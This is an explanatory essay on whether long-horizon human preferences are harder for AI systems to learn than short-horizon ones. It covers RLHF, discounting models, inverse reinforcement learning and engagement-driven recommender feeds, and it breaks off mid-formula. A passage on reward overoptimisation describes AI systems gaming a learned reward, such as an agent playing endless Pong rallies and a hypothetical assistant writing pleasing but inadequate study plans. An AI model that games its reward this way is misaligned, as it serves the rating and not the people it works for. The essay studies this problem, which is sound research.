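# Are long-horizon human preferences harder to learn than short-horizon ones?

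## What "horizon" and "harder to learn" mean

In preference learning, a machine learning system uses evidence about people to infer what they want, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. The evidence may be behaviour, such as clicks and purchases, or judgements, such as star ratings and choices between two answers. Recommender systems on video and shopping sites learn this way, and chatbot developers use people's judgements to shape how the underlying language model replies.

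Most of this evidence arrives within seconds of the event it concerns. But much of what people want, such as a degree, good health or the ability to speak another language, is months or years away. Researchers often suppose that these longer-range wants are harder to learn. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) objects that current training methods treat what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes a similar complaint and calls for preference datasets with longer time horizons. Both papers describe something developers have left out, but that doesn't show it is hard to learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, does claim there is a difficulty. It says developers rarely measure longer-horizon outcomes and struggle to turn them into the dense training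 signals their methods use.

Suppose a student asks an AI assistant for a six-month study plan for an exam. She rates the plan right after reading it, again after a week of trying to follow it, and once more after the exam. At the first rating, she can tell whether the plan is clear and looks complete. At the second, she also knows whether it fits around her job. At the third, she knows her grade, but not what grade a different plan would have brought her. Whether the preference behind her last rating is harder to learn than the one behind her first depends on what is "long" about it and what counts as "hard".

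### From judgements to a trained system

The standard way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. For many goals, nobody can write that reward down. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of two chatbot poems about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can look up which poem is better, as they could look up who is president, but people can say which they like more. RLHF learns a reward from such judgements and then trains the system to obtain it.

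Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could work on hard tasks with little human time. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari video games, and never saw the true score. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and adjusted its behaviour to earn more of the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model. The software picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The software also trained the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far, using the standard Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the wider the gap in predicted reward between two clips, the more likely a person is to choose the higher-scoring one.

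Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took an average of three to five seconds to answer each query. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. One robot learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from another 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. These judgements are short-horizon in almost every respect because the clip shows most of what matters. One exception was the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

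For language models the recipe has three stages, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out in their current form. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers. In the last stage reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

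where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers π has moved from the old one π_ref, and β sets the price of moving.

This procedure doesn't specify when people give their ratings. A developer could fit the reward model to the student's rating after the exam or to her rating on first reading. If the developer collects only first-reading ratings, the reward model will learn to predict those, and the last stage will train the assistant to earn high ones.

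### Four senses of horizon

Outcome delay is the time between a system's action and the result the person cares about. For the study plan it is six months.

Episode length is the number of steps or decisions that someone judges or rewards as a whole. The study plan may be a single reply, so its episode is short although its outcome delay is long. A coding agent that takes several hundred steps overnight and runs the tests in the morning has a long episode and a short outcome delay. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes training over many conversational turns, which lengthens the stretch of dialogue that a system optimises, from its own subject, which is what happens after the conversation, when people act on what they read.

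A person's goal can also be far off even when the system's action has a quick result. Suppose the student wants to become a doctor in ten years. If she asks the assistant to book her exam place, the assistant succeeds or fails within a minute. She can also state her ten-year goal in one sentence today, so a distant goal isn't necessarily hidden.

The last sense of "horizon" is how long the person reflects before judging. The student could rate the plan after ten seconds, or after an evening spent comparing it with the syllabus and talking to a teacher. The plan and the exam date are the same in both cases.

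In ordinary life these senses occur together, since a person who waits before judging usually has more time to think and more evidence. Gebreegziabher and colleagues ran a two-week trial in which eight people rated their chatbot conversations immediately. Some rated them again when a browser extension detected a related later event, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. When participants revised a rating, they attributed the change to checking the advice against other sources or reconsidering their options, not to the passage of time alone. Eight people's accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence, but they suggest that any comparison of early and late ratings has to separate the effect of delay from the effects of new evidence and further thought.

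### Four measures of difficulty

The most familiar measure of difficulty is the number of labels, meaning individual human judgements, that a system needs in order to reach a given quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a given number can buy. In their mathematical model the true reward of each possible answer varies with standard deviation σ, and any one prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. With M comparisons, and a cap K on the KL divergence from the starting model, the expected gain in true reward is at most

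σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

They also constructed cases that come within a constant factor of this ceiling. In their experiments, a large reward model stood in for the human judge and supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to smaller models, and the results closely fitted the predicted shape. Because of the logarithm, adding labels increases the gain slowly. Where labels are the tighter of the two limits, doubling the gain requires multiplying the logarithm by four, which means going from about a thousand relevant comparisons to about a trillion.

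The formula does not include time, so a comparison made after the exam counts the same as any other. Noisy judgement lowers the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee but does not change the law's form. If late ratings were merely noisier than early ones, then this theory would predict a smaller guaranteed gain but no new kind of obstacle. A long horizon could still make preferences harder to learn by making late ratings scarce, or by making each rating less informative about other students' plans, which corresponds to a smaller p.

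The wait for results is a separate difficulty. A thousand students can follow a thousand plans in parallel, so the developer can collect all the grades after six months. But spending more money cannot shorten the wait, and the assistant that wrote the plans may be out of date before the grades arrive.

A result from reinforcement learning theory shows how much these two measures can differ. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) defines "horizon" as episode length and scales the reward so that the total for an episode never exceeds 1, however many steps it has. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that, even with this scaling, the number of episodes a learner needs must grow at least in proportion to the number of steps. The 2020 paper disproved this by showing that the number need grow only with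 powers of the logarithm of the episode length. Going from 10 steps to 10,000 multiplies that logarithm by four. But each episode has a thousand times as many steps, so a learner that runs its episodes one after another still takes far longer. The environment supplies the rewards, so the theorem doesn't involve human judgement, and the proof covers only problems small enough to list every situation in a table. The bound also rises steeply with the number of situations, roughly as its fifth power. Long tasks in the world tend to be more varied too, and that variety may add more to the number of episodes needed than the length does.

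Some error remains even with unlimited labels. A million first-reading ratings would give a very precise average first-reading rating, but wouldn't show how well the plans work for the exam. More data also doesn't help when several explanations fit it. A student who skips revision every Friday may care little about the exam, or she may care a great deal but have present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses Armstrong and Mindermann's result that even a learner that favours simpler explanations cannot rule out the absurd one that people consistently act against their own wishes. This applies to short-term choices, such as what to have for lunch, as much as to long-term ones, such as which career to pursue.

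Two sources of lasting error do involve time. First, many systems use a Markovian reward, which depends only on the present state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such a reward cannot express a preference about a pattern over time. The student may want to spread her revision evenly over the months, but if the state in March records only that she has covered half the syllabus, the reward is the same whether she worked steadily or crammed in one weekend. More labels will not fix this, though a richer description of the state or of the reward can. Second, people change. Lambert stresses that people's preferences keep drifting with experience, so the student may want a different career by the summer, but a reward function still returns the same number for a given input.

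The last measure is whether a learned preference holds up when a system optimises hard for it. A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still be wrong about the unusual answers it scores highest. For example, an assistant optimised hard for ratings given on first reading might write study plans that are pleasant to read but too light to get a student through the exam. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in Pong when they gathered all their comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people, so that the true reward was known. True reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then stalled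 or fell. A KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true reward. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the permitted divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In AI safety the question goes back largely to Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 experiments. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, he describes two ends of a range of things people may mean by an AI that "learns what I want". The ambitious version learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years it might choose quite different subgoals from the person's own. The narrow version learns the subgoals the person is already pursuing, such as making an appointment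 for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, and corrects only errors that the person would recognise. A narrow assistant would build the student a timetable, while an ambitious one might conclude that she should not sit the exam.

Christiano expects the ambitious version to be much harder, and he does not see how to solve it even with unlimited computing power. Solving it requires understanding people's preferences in areas, such as weighing their own welfare against other people's, where they are very uncertain and answer simple questions inconsistently. He doubts that a unified "what I want" exists in many of these cases. It also requires extending those preferences to radically unfamiliar matters, such as population ethics and technologies nobody has foreseen.

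Very little of this is about time. People also contradict themselves about short-term matters, such as what they owe a stranger they will meet this afternoon. One of Christiano's examples of inconsistency, the choice between activities we really want to pursue and those we enjoy in the moment, can come up on any free evening. In defending the narrow approach, he thinks a narrow learner could robustly learn goals that a person may hold for decades, such as acquiring resources and remaining in effective control of the AI systems they deploy. On his account, these goals are learnable because people are clear about them and a system can keep asking as circumstances change.

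Later writers have used "narrow" in ways that have even less to do with time. *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour we want within a limited domain, and by that definition nearly all existing work on preference learning is narrow. Systems can be more or less narrow, depending on the breadth of situations they must handle. A system that learns which food someone likes is near the narrow end of this scale, and a system that works out a person's life goals and helps with them in both the short and the long term is near the broad end.

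### Act-based agents and preferences on reflection

In a companion post on Arbital, Christiano groups three designs under the name "act-based agents". An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, an imitation learner does what the user would tell it to do, and a narrow value learner does what the user would prefer it to do. All three are based on the user's short-term preferences, which Christiano argues makes them tolerant of mistakes. He says a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they do not want it to kill them, and one that is roughly right will ask before acting and will not manipulate the answer. However, such agents "only have as much foresight as the user".

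In a comment on the post, Ryan Carey accepted the argument for a system that picks from things people normally do. He doubted it for a system that searches for the highest-scoring action, since the search may find an extreme option that nobody had considered. His objection concerns hard optimisation, and shortening the horizon does not by itself remove it. Christiano and the researcher Richard Ngo have debated a separate question, whether good behaviour learned on short tasks carries over to long ones.

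The term "short-term" misled many readers of these posts. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, collected the clarifications in *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is Christiano's scheme for training AI systems with the help of other AI systems. Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean what a person would want after long thought with good help, not what they would say or choose now. Act-based agents in the current sense therefore aim at "short-term preferences-on-reflection", meaning what you would want to happen soon if you had thought about it for a long time. One reader asked whether this would commit an assistant to serving junk food, since people enjoy it in the short run. Christiano replied that he ranks events in the near future largely by what they lead to later.

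A chess player can have preferences about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, and about the fulfilling life to which the win might contribute. Christiano used these examples to acknowledge that many things change as the horizon lengthens and that he could not say which of them matter for learning. AlphaZero, a chess program, combines a neural network that proposes promising moves with a search through possible continuations. Its long-term preference, loosely speaking, is to win. Its short-term preference is the move the network proposes first, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a long search. If the search is good enough, the value AlphaZero assigns to a move approaches the true probability of winning after that move.

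A preference about the next move can therefore reflect full knowledge of the rest of the game. Similarly, the timetable the student would want this week, if she had thought it through knowing fully how such exams go, covers only Monday to Friday, but an assistant would need to know a good deal about the exam to learn that preference.

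## When people's choices conflict over time

An assistant can aim at what the student would want after reflection only if her reflections on different days agree. On Sunday she may want to spend Friday evening revising, and on Friday she may want to go out, even though she has learned nothing new in between. A system that learns from both choices has to fit one reward function to two conflicting preferences, unless its developers specify which one to ignore.

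Economists usually describe such conflicts with models of discounting, in which a person gives a reward less weight the later it arrives.

### Discounting and reversals

Under exponential discounting, each period of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ, so a reward t periods away has weight γ^t. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 is worth 9 a day away and 8.1 two days away. Delaying two options by a month shrinks their values in the same proportion, so a person still ranks them the same way. Even a very impatient person never abandons a plan merely because its date has arrived. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites a 1955 proof by Strotz that no other form of discounting has this property.

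The β–δ model adds a single extra penalty for everything that is not immediate. Rewards now, one period away, two periods away and so on have weights 1, βδ, βδ² and so on. The factor δ measures ordinary long-run discounting and β, which is at most 1, measures present bias. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the RLHF objective.)

Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 1, so a person values all future days equally, but less than today. If she can have 5 units of benefit today or 8 tomorrow, she compares 5 with 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and takes the 5. If the same rewards are ten and eleven days away, she compares 0.6 × 5 = 3 with 4.8 and chooses the 8. But when the tenth day comes, she changes her mind and prefers the 5. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) cites Thaler's classic example from 1981, in which people who prefer one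 apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year.

In this model, the person prefers the 8 to the 5 whenever the choice is about a later day, and prefers the 5 only when she can have it today. To find out which reward she values more, an assistant would do better to ask her about next month than to watch what she chooses this afternoon.

Psychologists often use a smoother curve, hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt). Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a gym membership, taking k = 1. Buying the membership costs 1, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefits in the period after that are worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

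Her choice depends on how she plans. A "resolute" person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A "naive" one buys the membership expecting to use it, but goes home instead. A "sophisticated" one foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. All three have the same reward function and discount curve, but an observer who saw only that the sophisticated person never joined a gym could easily conclude that she doesn't care about fitness.

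### What choices leave open

Suppose again that someone takes 5 today over a later reward, and the observer doesn't know how much the later reward means to her. She may value it at 8 and discount it by a factor of 0.6, or value it at 5 and discount it by a factor of 0.96. Either way, the later reward is worth 4.8 to her today, so she takes the 5. An assistant that helped her wait would leave her better off by 3 in the first case and no better off in the second.

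Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved a general version of this for a standard economic model, in which people choose repeatedly among a few options and their choices contain some randomness. If we fix the discount factor, the distribution of the randomness and the values of one reference option, exactly one set of values for the other options reproduces the observed choices. This holds for any discount factor, including zero. So however much the student cares about her exam, her behaviour also fits someone who cares only about the present and enjoys revising.

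In a one-off choice, once we assume a distribution for the randomness in people's choices, we can infer how much more they value one option than another from how often they pick each. Magnac and Thesmar showed that these frequencies are not enough when choices have later consequences, because part of an option's appeal may come from what it leads to. But this problem arises as soon as there is a second period, whether a period lasts a minute or a decade. It also doesn't affect a system that only predicts what people will do in the same circumstances, since all the competing explanations predict the same choices.

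Problems arise when a system acts on the preference it has learned. In machine learning, inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a result also known in economics: even if the observer knows the discount factor and how actions change the world, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, because value can be moved between one moment and the next without changing what the person would choose. Skalse and Abate asked whether these shifts would also leave choices unchanged for a planner with a different discount function, such as an assistant that plans for a present-biased person as her more patient self would.

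When people's choices conflict over time, those choices generally do not reveal enough about their preferences to identify the best plan. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers tasks that end after a limited number of steps and in which actions have some effect on what happens next. If the person and the planner weight the next step differently relative to the present one, then for every reward function the person might have, another would produce exactly the same behaviour in her but a different best plan for the planner. This holds even with unlimited data, whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated.

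The earlier numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows that the person gives tomorrow a weight of 0.6 and that waiting is worth 4.8 to her today. Tomorrow's reward may be worth 8, or it may be worth nothing and the 4.8 may come from the waiting itself, perhaps from pleasant anticipation. In both cases she takes the 5. A planner who gives tomorrow full weight would have her wait in the first case, since 8 is more than 5, but take the 5 in the second, since 5 is more than 4.8.

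The theorem also applies to a person without present bias, who discounts exponentially and never changes her mind, if the assistant plans more patiently than she does. It doesn't show that the rival reward functions are plausible. Few people get all the value of an exam from looking forward to it, and an observer who knows this can rule out that explanation. But the theorem implies that the observer must get this knowledge from something other than the observed behaviour.

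### Evidence that narrows the possibilities

Choices made in advance are one useful kind of evidence. The person can be asked to choose between the same options when they are ten and eleven days away. If the later reward itself is worth 8 to her, she compares 3 with 4.8 and waits. If the value lies in the anticipation, the anticipation is also ten days away and worth 0.6 × 4.8 = 2.88, which is less than 3, so she still prefers the 5. An advance choice also distinguishes a present-biased person who values the later reward at 8 from someone who values it at 5 and discounts by a constant factor of 0.96 a day, because only the present-biased person switches to the later reward.

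Abbring and colleagues found that ordinary choices separate β from δ very poorly. Choices over two periods reveal at most the product βδ, since that is the only weight the person applies to the next period. A third period can separate the two factors in principle, but in simulations only the product was easy to estimate, because the factors enter the equations almost interchangeably. They suggest looking for reversals, or for people who willingly restrict their own future options, such as savers who lock their money away. Someone who pays to restrict her options shows that she expects to be tempted and doesn't want to give in.

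Economists have long measured how much an exponential discounter values the future by using events that change future payoffs but not present ones. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from American drug insurance. Patients in one dataset paid 25% of their drug costs until their yearly total reached $2,510, and then paid the full price up to $5,726. A patient just below the threshold pays the same for today's prescription as one far below it, but today's purchase brings the higher price closer. If she cuts back before reaching the threshold, she is taking that future price into account.

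Abbring and Daljord proved that such evidence narrows the discount factor to a limited set of values, sometimes more than one, although many researchers had assumed it identifies a single value. In one of their examples, the same data fit discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95. A person may respond only slightly to a future change because they care little about a large difference or because they care a lot about a small one, and the size of the difference depends on how far ahead they look.

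Observing the same decision at several dates also helps. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) uses the example of firms that decide whether to repair a machine. A repair benefits a firm for longer if its contract has several years left, so firms behave differently as the end approaches. Comparing repair rates at two dates for machines in the same condition removes the immediate cost and leaves the discount factor multiplied by an unknown change in the machine's future value. A third date supplies another equation, which eliminates the unknown. Firms in the example repair worn machines with probability 0.577, 0.602 and 0.673 at the three dates. Combined with the repair rates for machines in good condition, these probabilities give a discount factor of 0.80. With only two dates, any factor between 0 and 1 would fit.

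This result assumes that immediate payoffs stay the same over time, which isn't true for a student who comes to enjoy her subject as she learns it. It also assumes exponential discounting, and it can require a lot of data. Liu and Lin simulated decisions over seven dates with a true discount factor of 0.8. In one of their more informative designs, the typical error was still 0.055 after a million histories.

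Observing someone in a different setting can reveal more about their preferences than observing them for longer in the same one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, reports a 2021 proof that observing one agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine its rewards up to a constant. It also reports a 2024 result that observing experts with different planning horizons reveals their rewards and discount factors. The study assistant might therefore learn more from a few weeks in which the student's circumstances change, such as when she moves to a flat far from her friends, than from another year of ordinary Fridays.

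### Inferring preferences from mistakes

Another approach is to model people's mistakes and infer which combination of preferences and mistakes best explains what they did. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system that treats their smoking as a preference with random noise may predict their behaviour very well but still get their values wrong.

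Their test case is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth has the same preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. In the model, each restaurant gives some pleasure on arrival and some a little later, and hyperbolic discounting makes an immediate pleasure especially tempting when it is near. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will give in to this temptation, while Beth is sophisticated and plans her route around it.

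To infer preferences from the route, the program compares many possible people, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own lapses and how randomly they act. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have walked that way. If Alice knows the area, her route suggests either that she acts very randomly or that she is naive and likes the café more than the donuts. If she is naive, she can't like the café very much more, or she would have walked past the donut shop.

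Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people who had already seen the walker visit the café rated explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's, giving the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it. In the second, people saw no earlier visits and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's. Both they and the model now favoured simple preferences and false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open, over temptation. In the third, 50 people saw the same walker choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people said the walker did. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

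The agreement in the third experiment is weaker than it looks. A probability of 0.59 and a 54% share of respondents are different quantities, and the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so it is consistent with an even split. The walkers were also invented, so the experiments could show only that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, not that either are correct about a real person. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses. With its extra assumptions, their model can infer that someone prefers the option they chose less often, which no method that simply counts choices can do. This matters for any system that learns from habits, including platforms whose users are torn between impulse and reflection.

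### Impatience as poor foresight

All these models assume that impatient people care less about the future. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, offer a rival explanation, in which people care about the future as much as the present but see it less clearly. Their example is a driver who hits a pothole because it looked small from a distance, not because she cared less about a bump that was a few seconds away.

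Suppose a future event has true value u. The person imagines it and gets a noisy impression s = u + ε, where the error ε is zero on average. Its variance grows in proportion to the delay t, so it equals σ_ε² t. She also knows from experience that events of this kind have average value μ and variance σ_u². Bayes' rule tells her to combine the two, trusting the impression less the noisier it is. Her best estimate is

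μ + D(t)(s − μ), where D(t) = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_ε² t) = 1/(1 + αt) and α = σ_ε²/σ_u².

The errors cancel across many people, so if the usual value μ is zero, the average estimate is D(t) × u. This is the hyperbolic discount curve, even though the people in the model don't discount the future.

The model also reproduces reversals. With α = 1 per day and the same two rewards, people see today's 5 clearly but on average estimate tomorrow's 8 at 4, so most take the 5. When the rewards are ten and eleven days away, the average estimates are 0.45 and 0.67, and most people would choose the 8. Gabaix and Laibson prove that a "confused social scientist" who fitted an ordinary discounting model to such choices would recover D(t) and mistake it for a taste for early rewards.

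The two accounts call for different kinds of help. A person who knows she has present bias may want an assistant to hold her to her plans. That wouldn't help someone with poor foresight, who needs a better picture of what her options lead to. Gabaix and Laibson argue that her apparent impatience should be ignored when judging what is good for her, because it would vanish if she were fully informed. An assistant that learned this impatience as a preference would be copying her forecasting errors.

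We can also use their equations to estimate how much harder distant preferences are to learn. When two options are equally far off, D(t) cancels out, so delay affects the comparison only by adding noise to people's impressions. The number of comparisons needed to find out which option people prefer therefore grows roughly in proportion to the delay. A preference about something 26 weeks away would take about 26 times as many comparisons as the same preference about something a week away. More comparisons can overcome this noise, but they can't correct a mistaken view of the future that people share, which could easily arise when people rate advice before they know its consequences.

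Several findings fit the idea that foresight matters. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but discounted very little when the same choice was presented as foraging. Liebman and Luttmer sent older workers information about the benefits of claiming Social Security later, and early retirement fell by four percentage points over the next year. Imas and colleagues found that people given an extra hour to think about how to schedule an unpleasant task chose more patiently, though the wait might also have let an urge pass.

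Gabaix and Laibson also point out that few people pay to restrict their own choices. This counts against widespread sophisticated present bias, but naive people wouldn't pay either, because they don't expect to give in. Gabaix and Laibson accept that present bias and poor foresight coexist. Poor foresight alone can't easily explain the smoker who knows the risks and regrets each cigarette.

### Which wish counts

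Better information would not settle every conflict. In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines someone who does not want to live past 100 but always wants to live another year. The two wishes are compatible at 60 but conflict at 99. A system could model both wishes perfectly and predict everything the person will say at every age, but that would not determine which wish it should serve.

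Armstrong argues that people often have no settled view on which of their conflicting wishes they would rather act on, and that how they are asked can shape the view they form. In his example, an assistant runs such a person's diary and must arrange a meeting with one of two philosophers. One argues for following long-term preferences and the other for short-term ones, and the person will permanently adopt the view of whichever philosopher they meet first. The assistant can't find out what the person wants and then act on it, because its choice of meeting determines what the person will want.

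One commenter questioned whether the short-term wish amounts to wanting to live forever, since nobody in the story asks for that. Armstrong replied that it follows from applying the wish for one more year repeatedly. The commenter also proposed arranging the meeting with the short-term philosopher, arguing that it would save time and that long-term aims first require an understanding of short-term ones. These are reasons for a particular choice, but they come from the commenter's values rather than from anything the person wants.

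Gabaix and Laibson's account suggests a more substantial reply. At 60, the person may be unable to picture life at 99 accurately, and may imagine it as worse than it turns out to be. The later wish would then deserve more weight because it rests on better information. If people stopped wanting to die at a hundred after spending time with contented 99-year-olds, that would support this explanation. But someone might foresee old age accurately and still think that a life should have an end, and for that person the conflict would remain.

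In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Armstrong tries some general solutions to this kind of conflict. The person in the model has a long-term source of reward and a short-term one, such as food or sex, whose weight falls much faster the further in the future it is. The short-term reward returns to full weight each day, so it keeps disrupting the person's long-term plans. An assistant could apply today's weighting of the future permanently, but the short-term reward would soon count for almost nothing. If its weight halves every day, it falls below a thousandth of its starting value within ten days, and the person loses nearly all pleasures of that kind. Giving both rewards constant weights avoids this, but then short-term pleasures dominate long-term plans far more than they ever did. Armstrong's third option is to choose weights that roughly preserve the person's present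 mix of work and indulgence but achieve it more efficiently. This suits people who see their indulgences as part of who they are, but not those who see them as sins.

One reader doubted that the model describes human decisions well enough to be useful. Another argued that freezing preferences is correct by definition, because people who design an agent to act for them should give it the preferences they have at that moment. But this argument applies equally at any moment. For the person who always wants one more year, it supports freezing their preferences at 60, when they want to stop at a hundred, and also at 99, when they want to go on.

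## What people click on and what they say they want

Companies that run social media and video feeds face conflicts like these every day, and they mostly resolve them in favour of behaviour. Their software ranks posts by predicted engagement, meaning observed behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). If someone watches short videos for an hour and then says she wishes she had gone to bed, the software learns from the hour of watching. It rarely has a record of her stated preference, which is what she says she wants when someone asks.

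Many people would say that clicks reveal short-term preferences, surveys reveal long-term ones, and the two conflict. If they are right, recommender systems offer the largest body of evidence that long-horizon preferences are harder to learn.

### Two selves sharing a feed

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

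In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one feed. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. If it does, the user continues without really deciding to. Otherwise, the reflective self chooses whether to stay. The reflective self remains interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, an item is worth v on average. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and the value of that alternative is W.

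A visit therefore has two parts. The part that the reflective self wants lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, the user stays until the impulsive self lets go, which takes another p/(1−p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding the parts together gives

expected length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p).

Moreishness makes the visit longer and less valuable. Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. If the platform changes only the moreishness of its content, the results are as follows.

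| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

An engineer who tried these settings in order would see engagement rise at every step until the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, visits are longest at the setting where they are worth nothing to the user.

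The engineer could also have lengthened visits from 10 items to 14 by making the content interesting for longer. With p at 0 and q at about 0.93, a visit again lasts 14 items but is worth 7, compared with 1 in the moreish version. The engineer therefore can't tell from the average length of a visit which kind of improvement the platform has made.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that is hard to leave may also be more enjoyable, and up to a point the user can gain from both. Engagement can also be a poor measure of what serves users even when there is no impulsive self. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question, but the short one serves them better.

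Surveys can help a platform tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they had wanted to stay, because in the model any time beyond that comes from moreishness. They also suggest checking whether people report more value after longer sessions, but a positive result doesn't rule out harm from moreishness. With p at 0.8 in the example above, the user's interest still tends to outlast the impulse, so beyond about ten items, longer visits are better on average. A platform could find that its longest sessions were its most satisfying and miss that moreishness had reduced the value of a visit by four-fifths.

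The impulsive self resembles someone with present bias, but the model contains no distant outcomes. The reflective self looks ahead only to the end of the visit. It wants to spend this evening differently, and it could say so immediately. Kleinberg and colleagues also count only the reflective self's preferences as the user's own, so they assume an answer to Armstrong's question about which of two conflicting wishes a system should serve.

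### Steering a feed by refusing things

A user who understands this might try to train the feed by refusing things she would enjoy. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out how far ahead she must look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, the reflective self decides whether to open an item, the impulsive self determines how long she stays with it, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold her attention the longest. In one example, a person wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once she puts the singer on, she listens for a long time, so a service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer.

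Suppose that while she works, a calm track is worth 10 to her and a song by the singer is worth 9. If she accepts what the service offers, she gets 9 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing this time but 10 every time afterwards. Let γ be the weight she gives the next interaction relative to the present one. Shirali defines her effective horizon as 1/(1−γ) and shows that refusing pays only if

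1/(1−γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)),

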